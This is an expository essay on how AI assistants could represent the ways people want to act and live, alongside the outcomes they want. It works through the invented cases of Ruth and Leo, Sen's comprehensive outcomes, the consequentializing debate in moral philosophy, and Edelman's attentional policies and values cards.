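# Representing How People Want to Live, and Not Only What They Want to Achieve, in AI Systems

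## What it means to value a way of acting

People care about how they act as well as what their actions bring about. A person may want to be dutiful, honest or spontaneous, and may count that as part of a good life whatever else comes of it. An AI assistant that works for someone over months or years needs a model of what that person wants. Most methods for building such a model record goals, rankings of outcomes or numerical rewards. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed different ways for it to also represent how a person wants to live.

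A *way of acting*, or manner, is how a person does something, as distinct from the result. A *way of living* is a way of acting that a person keeps to across many situations and considers part of living well. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to represent human values for AI, gave honesty as an example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said people want honesty from one another partly because it helps them coordinate, but also because there is "a way of living honestly" that they prefer and endorse in their own lives.

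### Ruth and Leo

Two invented people, Ruth and Leo, each have an assistant. Ruth visits her father every Sunday because she said she would. Leo travels without deciding in advance where he will sleep. Ruth's assistant represents what she wants only as "father is not lonely", and Leo's represents what he wants only as "has a bed for the night". Neither entry is false, since Ruth would hate her father to be lonely and Leo does want a bed.

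After Ruth has a hard week, her assistant offers to send a neighbour to see her father on Sunday so that she can rest. Ruth would break her word by accepting, yet judged by the entry on file the offer is a good one, perhaps better than her own visit, since the neighbour plays chess. The entry also fails if her father joins a choir, makes friends and is no longer lonely. The file then contains no reason for Ruth to visit, but she still has one, because she said she would come.

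Leo's assistant books him a room in every town three weeks ahead, at a good rate, so he has a bed every night. But this is no longer the trip he set out on, because when a stranger on the bus tells him about a village up a side valley, he already has a paid room in the other direction.

A natural fix is to write fuller entries, such as "Ruth has visited her father as she promised" or "Leo chose his bed on the day". Some writers think this is enough, while others think it misdescribes what Ruth and Leo care about.

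### The basic vocabulary

A *goal* is something a person is trying to bring about, such as Leo's goal of reaching the coast this afternoon. An *end-state* is a condition of the world, or of a life, that a person wants to reach or keep, such as Ruth's father having company. People value some things *instrumentally*, as means to something else, and others *terminally*, for their own sake. Leo values his rail pass instrumentally. It is much harder to say whether he leaves his nights open for its own sake or because doing so tends to produce better evenings, and he may not know himself.

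A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, as when Leo prefers a guesthouse to a hostel. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word can mean a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. Ruth's liking differs from her judgement and her choice on a wet Sunday when she would like staying on the sofa better but goes out because she thinks she should.

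A *utility function* gives each outcome a numerical score, with higher scores for preferred outcomes, such as three for the guesthouse, two for the hostel and zero for the bench. Theorems in decision theory, most famously John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, show that any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality has such a function. The scores show that Leo prefers the guesthouse, but not why he prefers it.

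Machine learning supplies the other terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation. Part of Leo's might be that when someone offers him a lift to a place he has never heard of, he accepts four times out of five. A *history*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of situations and actions: Ruth promises in March, drives over that Sunday, drives over the next, and so on to the present. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and engineers build the system to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard form the worth of a history ξ is a plain sum,

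U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the situation at each step and a the action. Suppose the reward is one for every night that Leo spends under a roof and nothing otherwise. A week with a roof every night then scores seven, whether he found the roofs at dusk or his assistant booked them three weeks earlier. For Ruth there is a further difficulty, since a reward that depends only on the latest step (a *Markovian* reward) does not easily express the keeping of an old promise.

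*Reward learning* is the inference of a reward function from a person's choices, comparisons or demonstrations. A system with data on forty Sunday visits might infer that Ruth finds her father's company highly rewarding. The most common method allows for mistakes by assuming that the chance of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the utility the person can expect from c, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. With β at zero, Leo picks between guesthouse and hostel at random. With β at one and the scores above, he picks the guesthouse about 73% of the time, and as β grows he almost always does. Reward learning works backwards from the observed picks to the scores.

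### Record, disposition and deliberation

A way of acting can consist of what a person did, what they would have done, or how they came to do it.

The *record* is what the person did and in what order. Ruth made a promise and then kept it every Sunday. Leo repeatedly arrived somewhere and then looked for a bed. The order matters because two travellers can sleep in the same seven beds and differ only in whether they booked before or after arriving.

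The *disposition* is what the person would have done in other circumstances. Ruth would have gone even if a cousin had been visiting, and she might well stop if her father released her from the promise. Leo would have turned down a perfect room that a friend offered him in advance. Behaviour is weak evidence of disposition. A traveller who loves to book ahead, but whose phone broke on the first morning, could leave the same record as Leo without sharing his disposition. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that people's choices give reliable information only about the choices they meet in real life, which makes it hard to model their preferences for rare situations such as emergencies. Sundays that would show whether Ruth goes out of duty or simple fondness may be just as rare.

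*Deliberation* covers what the person attended to and why. On Saturday night Ruth thinks "I said I would" and does not ask herself whether her father has other company. A daughter who dreaded her brother's reproaches could make the same visits, and would make them in most other circumstances too. Leo spends his afternoons noticing things, such as a poster for a village dance, an invitation, and a road that is not on his map. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, emphasizes this kind of noticing. In his example, he says something witty to colleagues, choosing it over other remarks or silence. But he had decided earlier to look for witty things to say, and that decision supplied the remarks he chose from. He thinks the earlier choice reveals more about him than the later one. He also thinks being cautious or bold with new friends may be something a person has adopted,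 not just a trait they were born with.

Ways of acting differ in what it takes to have them. Punctuality is almost entirely a matter of what a person does, so a log of arrival times would capture it. Spontaneity also depends on what the person would do in other circumstances, since a man who wanders only because his phone is dead is not spontaneous. Dutifulness seems to depend on the person's reasons as well. An assistant can easily log what Ruth did, but it must ask her or wait for an unusual Sunday to learn what she would have done. It can learn little about her reasons except from what she tells it.

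The grouping into record, disposition and deliberation is a reading aid, not an established taxonomy. It also differs from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's division of values into modes of conduct and end-states.

### The user's manner and the assistant's

The subject here is how users themselves want to act, which is a separate question from how they want their assistants to behave. Writing about AI often confuses the two. Leo might well want a methodical assistant that keeps track of the last bus so that he doesn't have to. Ruth might want hers to be brief or funny, but we couldn't infer from that how she wants to treat her father.

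Several recent studies of personalisation are about the assistant's manner. In *ProcessPrefBench*, Yang and Liu (2026) studied what they call process preferences, a user's standing standards for how work should be done. In one case, a user corrected a product analysis, asking for less on market share and more on who uses the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product without repeating the standard, and the test was whether a model would still apply it. Across 66 such cases from two users, three models scored 0.204 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2 when the prompt contained the earlier conversation. An AI judge also flagged 10.1% of those answers for fabricated evidence, against 5.8% of the answers produced without that conversation. Yang and Liu observe that remembering facts about a user does not teach an assistant how that user wants work done. The same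 applies to Ruth, whose assistant may have every fact about her father and still send the neighbour. But Yang and Liu measured the assistant's way of working, and their sample was very small.

Work on proactive assistants, which act before the user asks, also focuses on what users want to achieve more than on how they want to act. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) sorts users' preferences into five categories, including scheduling, communication style and autonomy (whether the assistant should ask before it acts). The category closest to a user's values is domain prioritization, and its example, "Prioritize energy efficiency over convenience", ranks results. *Deep Personalization* (2026) uses its final prompt to have a model condense its notes on one user into insights that connect the user's goals with when or how they want help. The model would have to record Leo's way of travelling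 as another of his goals.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of the character it wants its Claude models to have, deals with both questions. Most of it concerns the assistant, including its honesty, judgement and care for the people it works with. It also asks the assistant to attend to the user's immediate desires, final goals, background desiderata (unstated standards that a response should meet), autonomy and wellbeing. The user's own manner has no heading, although Askell and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. If Leo says "don't book anything", autonomy covers him, because Claude is asked to respect users' decisions about their own lives. If he says nothing, the assistant would have to consider his way of travelling under wellbeing or final goals.

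Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than its user's preferences. But what a good assistant would do for Ruth on a Saturday night depends on how she wants to live, so a developer who took their advice would still need a way to represent that.

### Loose words: values, goals and preferences

The literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, gives limited help with terms. Gabriel quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the purpose we really desire, the Asilomar AI Principles on human values, and a later group of researchers on the user's intentions. These sound alike, and he argues that they differ significantly. He separates six things with which an AI could align:

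1. Instructions: the agent does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
4. Informed preferences or desires: it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
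6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

The list sorts aims by what the assistant should defer to: the person's words, their conduct, their better-informed self, their good, or morality. It does not distinguish aims about results from aims about ways of acting, so Ruth's and Leo's aims could fall almost anywhere on it. A neighbour could satisfy the instruction "Make sure Dad has company on Sunday", but Ruth means more than that. Her behaviour shows that she prefers visiting to resting, but not why. Values in Gabriel's sense describe her aim well, since she thinks she ought to keep her promises. Leo does not think that anyone, himself included, morally ought to leave hotels unbooked, so such values describe his aim badly, even though travelling this way may matter more to him than many things he does think he ought to do.

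Usage remains inconsistent despite Gabriel's distinctions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should align with. Definitions of value alignment were often shallow, and some papers gave none. The review proposes that values are the most general and abstract of the three, that people form goals from their values in a particular context, and that preferences are priorities among options in light of both. These definitions are useful, but they have no obvious place for a way of acting. Leo's spontaneity is as abstract as any value, yet it shapes how he pursues his goals more than which goals he forms. The review is also inconsistent, because shortly after deriving goals from values, it describes values as expressions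 of our goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain of a similar problem in reward learning, where researchers tend to put preferences, goals, intentions and values under the label "reward".

### The main views

The usual approach ranks outcomes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking captures what a person chose but not why, so a visit made out of duty looks the same as one made out of fear of a brother's reproaches. There are four main proposals for improving on this approach.

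The economist Amartya Sen's work suggests still ranking outcomes but describing them more fully, so that "her father had company" and "her father had company because Ruth came as she had promised" count as different outcomes. For Edelman, a way of living is a standing choice of what to look for in a given kind of situation, which a person adopts as part of a good life or relationship and not as a means to something else. According to The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, rational people have no final goals and act well by fitting their actions to practices, such as mathematics or friendship, whose standards of good action come from the activity itself. Those who favour what Edelman and colleagues call values as text would write "Ruth keeps her word" in ordinary language, without a theory of what a value is, and rely on a language model to work out what that implies on a Saturday night.

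## The view that a way of acting is part of the outcome

The simplest way to repair Ruth's file is to use the fuller entry, which includes her promise in the outcome. Her assistant can then store her preference for making the visit herself, rather than having the neighbour do it, in the same form as her preference for tea over coffee. A ranking need not be limited to how things stand at the end of the day. On this view, the assistant had the right kind of model, but its descriptions of outcomes left out too much.

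Amartya Sen worked out this position in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). He called the bare result of a choice, such as who ends up with which fruit, the *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* is the result together with the process that led to it, including who did the choosing and what else they could have chosen. Sen argued that people who care about the process can still be maximizers, as long as their preferences range over comprehensive outcomes.

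### The garden chair and the last mango

In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party sees which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host put him in it, but when he chooses for himself, he takes a worse one. His choice makes no sense if only culmination outcomes count, since he passes up the seat he would most like to have. Sen attributed this to *chooser dependence*, meaning that the guest's preference depends on who does the choosing. Leo's preferences also depend on who chooses. He would be happy in a room he found for himself at dusk, but less happy in the same room if someone had picked it for him.

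Sen gave four reasons why the guest might hold back. He may want a reputation for being considerate that could be useful to him later. He may think it wrong to grab the best chair and leave the other guests the worse ones. He may dislike the looks he would get on the way to it, so choosing the chair would make him enjoy it less. Or he may simply be following the convention for guests, without considering ethics or his own interests.

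These explanations imply different choices in other circumstances. If nobody could ever find out who had taken the best chair, a guest who cared only about his reputation, or only about the looks he would get, would sit in it. A guest who thought it wrong to take the chair would still leave it for someone else. Only this last guest clearly has a way of living in the sense used here, though a convention can become one if the person comes to endorse it. For this guest, the process matters in its own right, which is the subject of Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007). Comprehensive outcomes can represent the choices of all four guests. But all four rank "took the worse chair himself" above "took the best chair himself", so a fuller description of this one party would not show which reason a guest had.

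Sen's other example concerns *menu dependence*, where a person's preference between two options depends on what else is available. A guest who likes mangoes better than apples won't take the last mango. He takes the apple from a basket with one mango and one apple, but he takes a mango if the basket has a second one.

Most people would call this good manners, yet it breaks one of the basic conditions of rational choice theory, which Sen called basic contraction consistency. Write C(S) for the options a person is willing to choose from a menu S. The condition is that

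if x is in C(S), and T is a smaller menu drawn from S that still contains x, then x is in C(T).

Under this condition, taking away options a person did not choose should not change what they choose. Let S be the basket with two mangoes and an apple, and suppose the guest would take the mango on the left. If the mango on the right is removed, the condition implies that he should still be willing to take the left one, but he takes the apple. No fixed ranking of "this mango" and "this apple" can produce both choices, because one requires the mango to be strictly better and the other requires the apple to be.

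Describing the options as acts rather than kinds of fruit solves the problem. The guest ranks three acts in this order: taking a mango and leaving another, taking an apple, and taking the last mango. With two mangoes in the basket, he can do either of the first two, and he takes a mango. With one mango, he must choose between an apple and the last mango, and he takes the apple. One ranking now accounts for both choices, and they satisfy the condition because taking the last mango was not an option when there were two.

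### Constraints and preferences

Describing the polite guest as preferring the apple may seem odd, since he wants the mango and might say that he just doesn't take the last one. Sen took this second description seriously too. On it, a person may first narrow the menu S to a permissible part, K(S), and then choose what they like best from that part. The guest's preferences are then only about fruit, and he likes mangoes more than apples. His rule leaves only the apple when the basket has one mango. When the basket has two, the rule leaves everything, and he takes a mango.

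The two models predict the same choices. Sen pointed out that an "as if" preference can always reproduce the choices of someone acting under such a constraint, provided the preference may vary with the menu. He did not think this formal match settled which description was true of the person. Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant had both explained much human conduct by rules about action, and Sen thought a social scientist would want to know whether a person was following such a rule.

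The choice between the models matters in practice when an action's outcome is uncertain. If a person will not break a rule for anything, a ranking has to give that rule an enormous weight. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* restates an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, a requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Suppose that Ruth's assistant treats missing a Sunday at her father's in this way, and that a friend invites her to a party on Saturday night. The chance that she will miss Sunday is 1% if she stays at home and 2% if she goes out. Either chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the assistant cannot rank one evening above the other. It could instead compare the chances of a missed Sunday first and consider everything else only to break ties, but then it would reject every party that made a missed Sunday even slightly more likely.

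A finite weight gives more sensible advice. If a broken promise counts as −100 and the party as +5, the extra risk subtracts only 1, so Ruth should go to the party. But the same numbers imply that anything worth more than 100 would justify breaking the promise outright. Ruth might well stay away from her father's to take a sick child to hospital, but refuse to do so for any amount of money. Whether she accepts an excuse depends on the kind of reason as well as its size. A ranking can include that too, but describing the ranking then takes longer.

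### Restating moral views as rankings

Moral philosophers have tried the same move on a larger scale. *Consequentialism*, in its most familiar form, is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. A moral theory on which it is wrong to break promises, even when breaking them would do some good, seems to be a rival. To *consequentialize* the rival is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism yield the same verdicts. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, proposed a simple way to do this, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences", so that a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argued that this can be done for any plausible theory. If he is right, a ranking of outcomes can represent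 any plausible moral view about how to act, and it should be even easier to represent one person's ways of acting.

The move depends on a broad idea of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the person performed it, not only what the act causes. If Ruth visits, the outcome includes her having kept her word, even if this has no further effect on anyone.

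Besides including ways of acting, the ranking of outcomes has to depend on who is acting. The encyclopedia describes a man, Abe, who could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, so if outcomes were ranked only by the number of broken promises, Abe should break his, but by common sense he must not. Consequentializers, including Sen, have usually answered that the ranking should be relative to the person who acts. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the other two break theirs, while a bystander has no reason to share that preference. Ruth needs this kind of ranking. If her two brothers had also promised to visit, but would do so only if she stayed away, an assistant that maximized the number of promises kept in the family would tell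 her to stay at home.

Some philosophers object that this gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is a bad thing, this is because it is wrong to break promises. In Ruth's case, the worry is that she prefers a world in which she has kept her word because she gave her word, so the preference is not what explains her visit. Christopher Howard adds that the consequentialized version can make people sound self-absorbed, as though someone who refuses to kill one stranger to save five were mainly concerned with their own innocence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a reply to Howard that a person's preference about outcomes can itself rest on the respect they owe to others. Ruth can prefer the outcome in which she visits because of what she owes her father, so her preference is only part of the explanation.

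Others do not need the ranking to explain anything. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own nonconsequentialist moral theory so that he can use decision theory to work out what it requires when people lack information. Advocates of this practical use accept that the ranking may hide or distort the reasons behind the verdicts. An engineer could likewise require only that the file in Ruth's assistant produce the right advice about the party.

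### Whether a ranking of histories is empty

If a ranking can take in anything, it may rule nothing out. Let π be the rule that a person in fact follows, whatever it is, and give each possible history h the score

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that π allows, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Anyone who follows π gets the highest possible score and so maximizes U. This construction works for Leo, but it works equally well for a man who books ahead only in towns whose names have an even number of letters, or for one who tosses a coin at every junction. Since such a function exists for any conduct, we learn nothing about Leo from the fact that his conduct has one.

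The same worry applies to the philosophers' project. Brown (2011) describes it in *Consequentialize This*. If every moral view has a consequentialist version, then saying that right actions maximize the good amounts to saying that right actions are right. Brown argues that the claim isn't empty in this way, because some views have no consequentialist version. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are the ones ranked highest. He proves that this definition is equivalent to three conditions and finds moral theories that violate each of them.

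*Agent neutrality* requires that people who face the same set of possible worlds have the same right options. A theory on which each person should avoid violating rights themselves does not meet this requirement. Suppose that only you violate a right in one world and only I do in another. Under this theory, I should choose the first world and you should choose the second. One could instead make the ranking relative to each person, but Brown replies that there would then be many such rankings, because how one person's outcomes compare with another's would make no difference to what anyone should do. This is a problem for a moral theory meant for everybody, but it does little harm to an assistant that models only Ruth, since the assistant never needs to compare her place in the ranking with her brother's.

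*No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one option always be right. If Ruth has also promised a friend the same Sunday, she may feel that she does wrong whichever promise she keeps. But in a complete ranking of a finite set of options, at least one option always ranks highest, so the assistant would record her visit to her father as simply the right thing to do, with no reason for her to apologize to the friend. Dreier thinks theories that allow such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson would allow for them by letting the ranking run in a circle, so that every option has another above it, but Brown denies that a ranking may be circular.

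*Dominance* is the condition that matters most for ways of acting. It requires that if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates it counts an act as right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the act that produces 80 is wrong and the one that produces 100 is right. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the act that produces 80 becomes right although the 100 is still available. No fixed ranking can place the 80 both below the 100 and level with it. Most people would call a traveller easygoing if he was content with any room at least four-fifths as good as the best in town, and he would choose in exactly this pattern.

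The guest with the mangoes also violates dominance. When there are two mangoes, taking one is right by his standards and taking the apple is not, but when there is only one, he leaves it and takes the apple. Sen's redescription made his choices consistent. It would do the same for the easygoing traveller's if "the middling room when nothing much better was available" counted as a different outcome from "the middling room when there was a splendid one across the square".

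But the rescue also removes the test, because someone can violate dominance or contraction consistency only if the same option appears on two different menus, and no option does once its description includes the menu. Brown avoids this by stipulating that any set of possible worlds could be someone's menu, including sets that nobody could ever face. He concedes that if only realistic choices counted, people's menus might never overlap, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. The same reasoning applies to the baskets of fruit. The claim that the guest maximizes a preference is false if the options are described thinly, but full enough descriptions make it true whatever he takes.

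*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) uses a similar tension to attack the whole project. To succeed, a restatement must be a substantive form of consequentialism and yield the same verdicts as the original theory. The paper concludes that restatements of even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics cannot meet both requirements. If so, the failures extend well beyond the carefully chosen theories in Brown's examples. Virtue ethics is also the moral tradition closest to Ruth's and Leo's concerns, because it covers how a person acts as well as what they do.

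### Who decides which differences count

A defender of fuller descriptions can reasonably reply that, although it is empty to say Leo has some utility function over histories, attributing a particular one to him is a substantive claim. Suppose Ruth's assistant describes outcomes only by whether she kept a promise and whether her father had company, and ranks promises first. On this description, if she has promised to visit her father, she will go even if a cousin is there. If he releases her from the promise and the cousin is coming anyway, the description gives her no reason to go. If she still goes, the description is wrong, and perhaps she simply likes seeing him. It can be tested in this way because it is limited to two features. If the assistant could add a new feature after every surprise, it could make its description fit anything Ruth had done, but it could not predict what she would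 do next Sunday.

Whether the ranking adds anything to a theory's verdicts then depends on where the restriction comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two procedures for building a ranking. In the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, one starts from the target theory's verdicts and ranks the outcome of every permitted act above those of the forbidden alternatives. The ranking therefore always agrees with the verdicts and adds nothing to them. In the Coherentist Procedure, one also consults independent judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, and revises the verdicts and these judgements until they fit together. The two can conflict. For example, a theory might require a parent to turn in a daughter to the police, while most of us judge that the parent ought to prefer the outcome in which she is not turned in. Either the verdict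 or the judgement about preference must then be revised, so the ranking has some content that doesn't come from the verdicts.

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this restriction, the man who goes by the number of letters in a town's name can't count that number as a difference between outcomes, assuming there is no reason to care about it. The mango guest can count taking the last mango as a different outcome, since there is some reason not to take the last one. The restriction also requires someone to judge what is reasonable. A theorist who saw no point in leaving hotels unbooked would treat Leo's two trips as a single outcome, and would call him inconsistent for choosing between them as if they were different.

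In an AI system the restriction is usually a practical decision by engineers about what to record. Imagine a reward-learning system that watches the mango guest at twenty dinners, ten with each basket, and notes only whether he took a mango or an apple. It would see ten of each and infer that he was indifferent between them, although he likes mangoes better every single time. Adding "was it the last one?" would fix this case. But the engineers would have to think of it beforehand, and for every other user they would have to think of something else. (They usually also need the total score to break down into rewards for single steps, and there are theorems about what such rewards can express.)

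The remaining option is to let the person decide which differences count. Ruth knows better than an engineer or a philosopher which differences matter to her, and she could tell her assistant that it matters whether she comes herself. This seems to me the right answer for cases she has thought about, and it keeps the view that ways of acting are part of outcomes from being empty. It is harder to apply to cases she hasn't thought about. Suppose the road floods one Sunday, and the assistant must decide whether to suggest a video call. Her list contains "came herself" and "father had company", and a video call only partly fits each. To judge how much a call would matter to her, the assistant would need to know why Ruth cares about keeping her word, and critics of preferences complain that a ranking leaves out such reasons.

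## The view that a way of living is a choice of what to pay attention to

Edelman looks for those reasons earlier in the decision. Before Ruth can prefer a visit to a video call, both have to occur to her, and what occurs to her depends on what she is looking for. If she is looking for ways to keep her father company, she is likely to think of the neighbour who plays chess, but the neighbour may never occur to her if she is looking for what her father is counting on her to do. Edelman calls a standing choice of what to look for an *attentional policy*, and he argues that a person's values are the attentional policies they adopt as part of living well.

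He wrote his 2021 paper for fields such as welfare economics and recommender systems, which infer what is good for people from what they choose. He grants that choices are good evidence because they are fine-grained and cover every part of life, and because even people who can't explain themselves make them. But a choice shows only a preference among the options a person had. He therefore looks at how the person assembled those options, and then at why they look for options in that way.

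### Choosing what to look for

A policy here (not the machine-learning kind) is something a person does regularly, or whenever a certain context comes up, without weighing the costs and benefits each time. *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft of the theory from Values-Based Data Science & Design, gives "calling mom on Sundays" as an example of an ordinary policy and "looking for kind words when giving feedback" as an example of an attentional one. By that standard, Ruth's Sunday visits are an ordinary policy. If she has an attentional policy, it must underlie the visits, and may be a habit of noticing what people are relying on her for.

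Attentional policies are more specific than the words people use for their values. One person may be honest by attending to what she feels about each subject and letting it show, and another by noticing false impressions a listener could form and preventing them. An assistant could record both people as "honest", but the first might want help telling a friend that she is hurt, and the second might want help adding a qualification.

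Attention is also limited. Edelman would like his words to be kind, tactful, humble and inspiring all at once, but looking for something witty to say leaves him less attention for those qualities. People therefore adopt some attentional policies over others, much as they choose one option over another.

An interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy by asking about recent occasions and the options the person noticed. Someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable with friends should be able to recall several, including some she let pass. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable with his father or when he gives a stranger directions.

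### Telling a means from a part of living well

People adopt these policies for different reasons. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing. An employee chooses his words carefully because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. Edelman contrasts these two people with someone who has decided to be more honest with friends and recently told one of them about a struggle. The friendship feels closer, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful.

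All three can point to benefits, but the driver and the employee make what Edelman calls an *instrumental judgement*, that the policy will get them something they want. The third person makes a *constitutive judgement*, that honesty is part of what a good friendship is. She takes the benefits as evidence that honesty and friendship belong together, so she doesn't need to add them up again before every conversation. She would reconsider only if she began to think she was wrong about the overall pattern.

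Edelman proposes three tests for telling these judgements apart. In the first, the interviewer asks why the policy is wise. A few reasons that all point to one state of the world, such as staying alive, suggest that the policy is a means to that state. If the reasons are diffuse and the person feels they have only begun to discover the benefits, this suggests that following the policy is part of living well.

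The interviewer then asks the person to imagine that the reasons no longer held, for instance because she would have helpful friends whether or not she opened up to them. The interviewer asks whether she would drop the policy and feel better off, free to attend to something else, and whether she would gladly hand the task to a clone of herself or a machine, or keep it for herself.

The last test is what she pays attention to during the act. Someone who uses a policy as a means keeps part of her attention on the result, so she can change course if the policy isn't working, whereas someone who is honest with a friend for its own sake gives all her attention to being honest. Edelman reports that the three tests almost always agree, but doesn't say how many people he tried them on.

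Values-Based Data Science & Design presents a later version of the theory with a simpler test, which is whether a person's life would seem diminished if they never attended to something. When Edelman shops for breakfast, he considers what the food costs, how filling it is, how it will make him feel and how it tastes. He could stop attending to the cost and how filling the food is without any loss to his life, but not to how it tastes or makes him feel.

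### Ruth, Leo and Janet

Leo answers much as the theory predicts. When an interviewer asks why he leaves his evenings open, he mentions a wedding that strangers once invited him to, how different a town looks when he doesn't know whether he will stay, and several friends he would not otherwise have met. But he feels that these examples don't fully explain it. He wouldn't send a clone to see the village up the side valley, because he came to see it himself. He also doesn't check as he travels whether his method is producing enough good evenings.

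Ruth does less well on the first test. Her only reason for going on Sunday is that she said she would. If her father released her from the promise, she might be glad to spend the day on something else. Her policy therefore looks like a means, although she clearly acts from duty.

Part of the trouble is that the interviewer asked Ruth about this one visit rather than her policy of attending to what people expect of her. Her reasons for that policy may well be diffuse. For example, people can relax around her, and she doesn't have to reconsider every decision on a wet morning. But a stricter person might again reply that a promise is a promise. She would have only one reason, yet she wouldn't be pursuing a further result. Counting reasons seems to work better for openness with friends than for duty.

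Duty may fall outside the theory for another reason. Edelman excludes visions of how a family or a father should behave, and standards people try to conform to, as a different sense of "values". In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, he made a related distinction between norms, which we feel everyone has to follow, and values, where we would welcome a wiser version than our own. Keeping promises seems to be both a norm and a value. If Ruth keeps her promises only because a daughter should, Edelman might not count this as one of her values.

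The clone question can also mislead when an interviewer uses it alone. A man who runs a marathon only so that he can say he has run one would refuse to send a clone, because then he would not have run it himself. But he still wants an end-state, one that includes his own effort. The other two tests would probably reveal this, because he has only one reason for running and focuses on finishing.

Edelman's example is Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She explains that her children can't eat otherwise, that she would feel crushing guilt if she refused, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. A system that learned only from her choices would infer that she likes this sort of job. Edelman would first check that taking responsibility is one of her values, then ask what other options she considered. A wide variety would suggest that she was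 looking for ways to take responsibility and that the job expresses her values. A narrower range would suggest that she was looking for any job that would feed her family and that the choice reflects a tough situation more than her values.

He would give weight only to choices of the first kind when working out what people want. The second kind would be a reason to ask Janet whether she wishes her situation had been different. But how widely someone searches doesn't reliably show which kind of choice they are making. A very responsible parent with rent due on Friday might look at three advertisements and take the first offer, so Janet could be both acting on her values and trapped. Even so, an assistant that asked her would be less likely to keep finding her jobs like this one.

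### Interviews, values cards and the moral graph

Edelman used these interviews to clarify what a value is, and did not claim that they could be used to collect values on a large scale. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a method for doing so, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the questions.

They began with the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of values, which they summarize as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Taylor thought people use their values as a language for evaluating options, so that one option seems noble and another mundane. Someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend may want it to be open and to allow for intimacy. Intimacy is a value here because she cherishes it, whereas she wants the restaurant to be open only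 so that they can meet there.

People asked about their values usually reply with goals, rules or slogans, so the chatbot asks what they paid attention to in choices they have made. If a participant gives a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If they have no story of their own, it can ask about someone they admire. It then drafts a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to.

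Three people who all say "honesty" can end up with different cards. One attends to the limits of her evidence, another to wording that her listener might misunderstand, and a third to bodily sensations that show whether she endorses what she is saying. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a short talk on the method, describes such a value as "a way of acting in the world" and treats the list of what a person attends to as the part of the card that matters.

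A card for Ruth might list what her father took her promise to mean, moments when it would be easy to let him down quietly, and chances to tell him early if something has changed. When the road floods, her assistant could draw on the card to suggest that she ring him that morning, explain, and offer a video call at the usual hour. The neighbour's visit might still be welcome, but it would do little to address anything the card lists.

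Ruth's assistant would need only her own card. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to guide a model that serves everybody, so they also had to reconcile different people's cards. Their *moral graph* is a collection

G = (S, C, U, V, E),

where S is a set of scenarios in which it is unclear how a model should behave, C the moral contexts within them (such as advising someone in distress), U the participants, V their values cards, and E the edges that connect one card to another. An edge records that a majority of participants agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context. By "wiser" Klingefjord and colleagues mean that once a person has learned to choose by the new value, they no longer need the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it with other concerns.

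For example, participants thought it wiser to spark a child's curiosity than to instil discipline, because both are meant to foster a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other would only change the focus.

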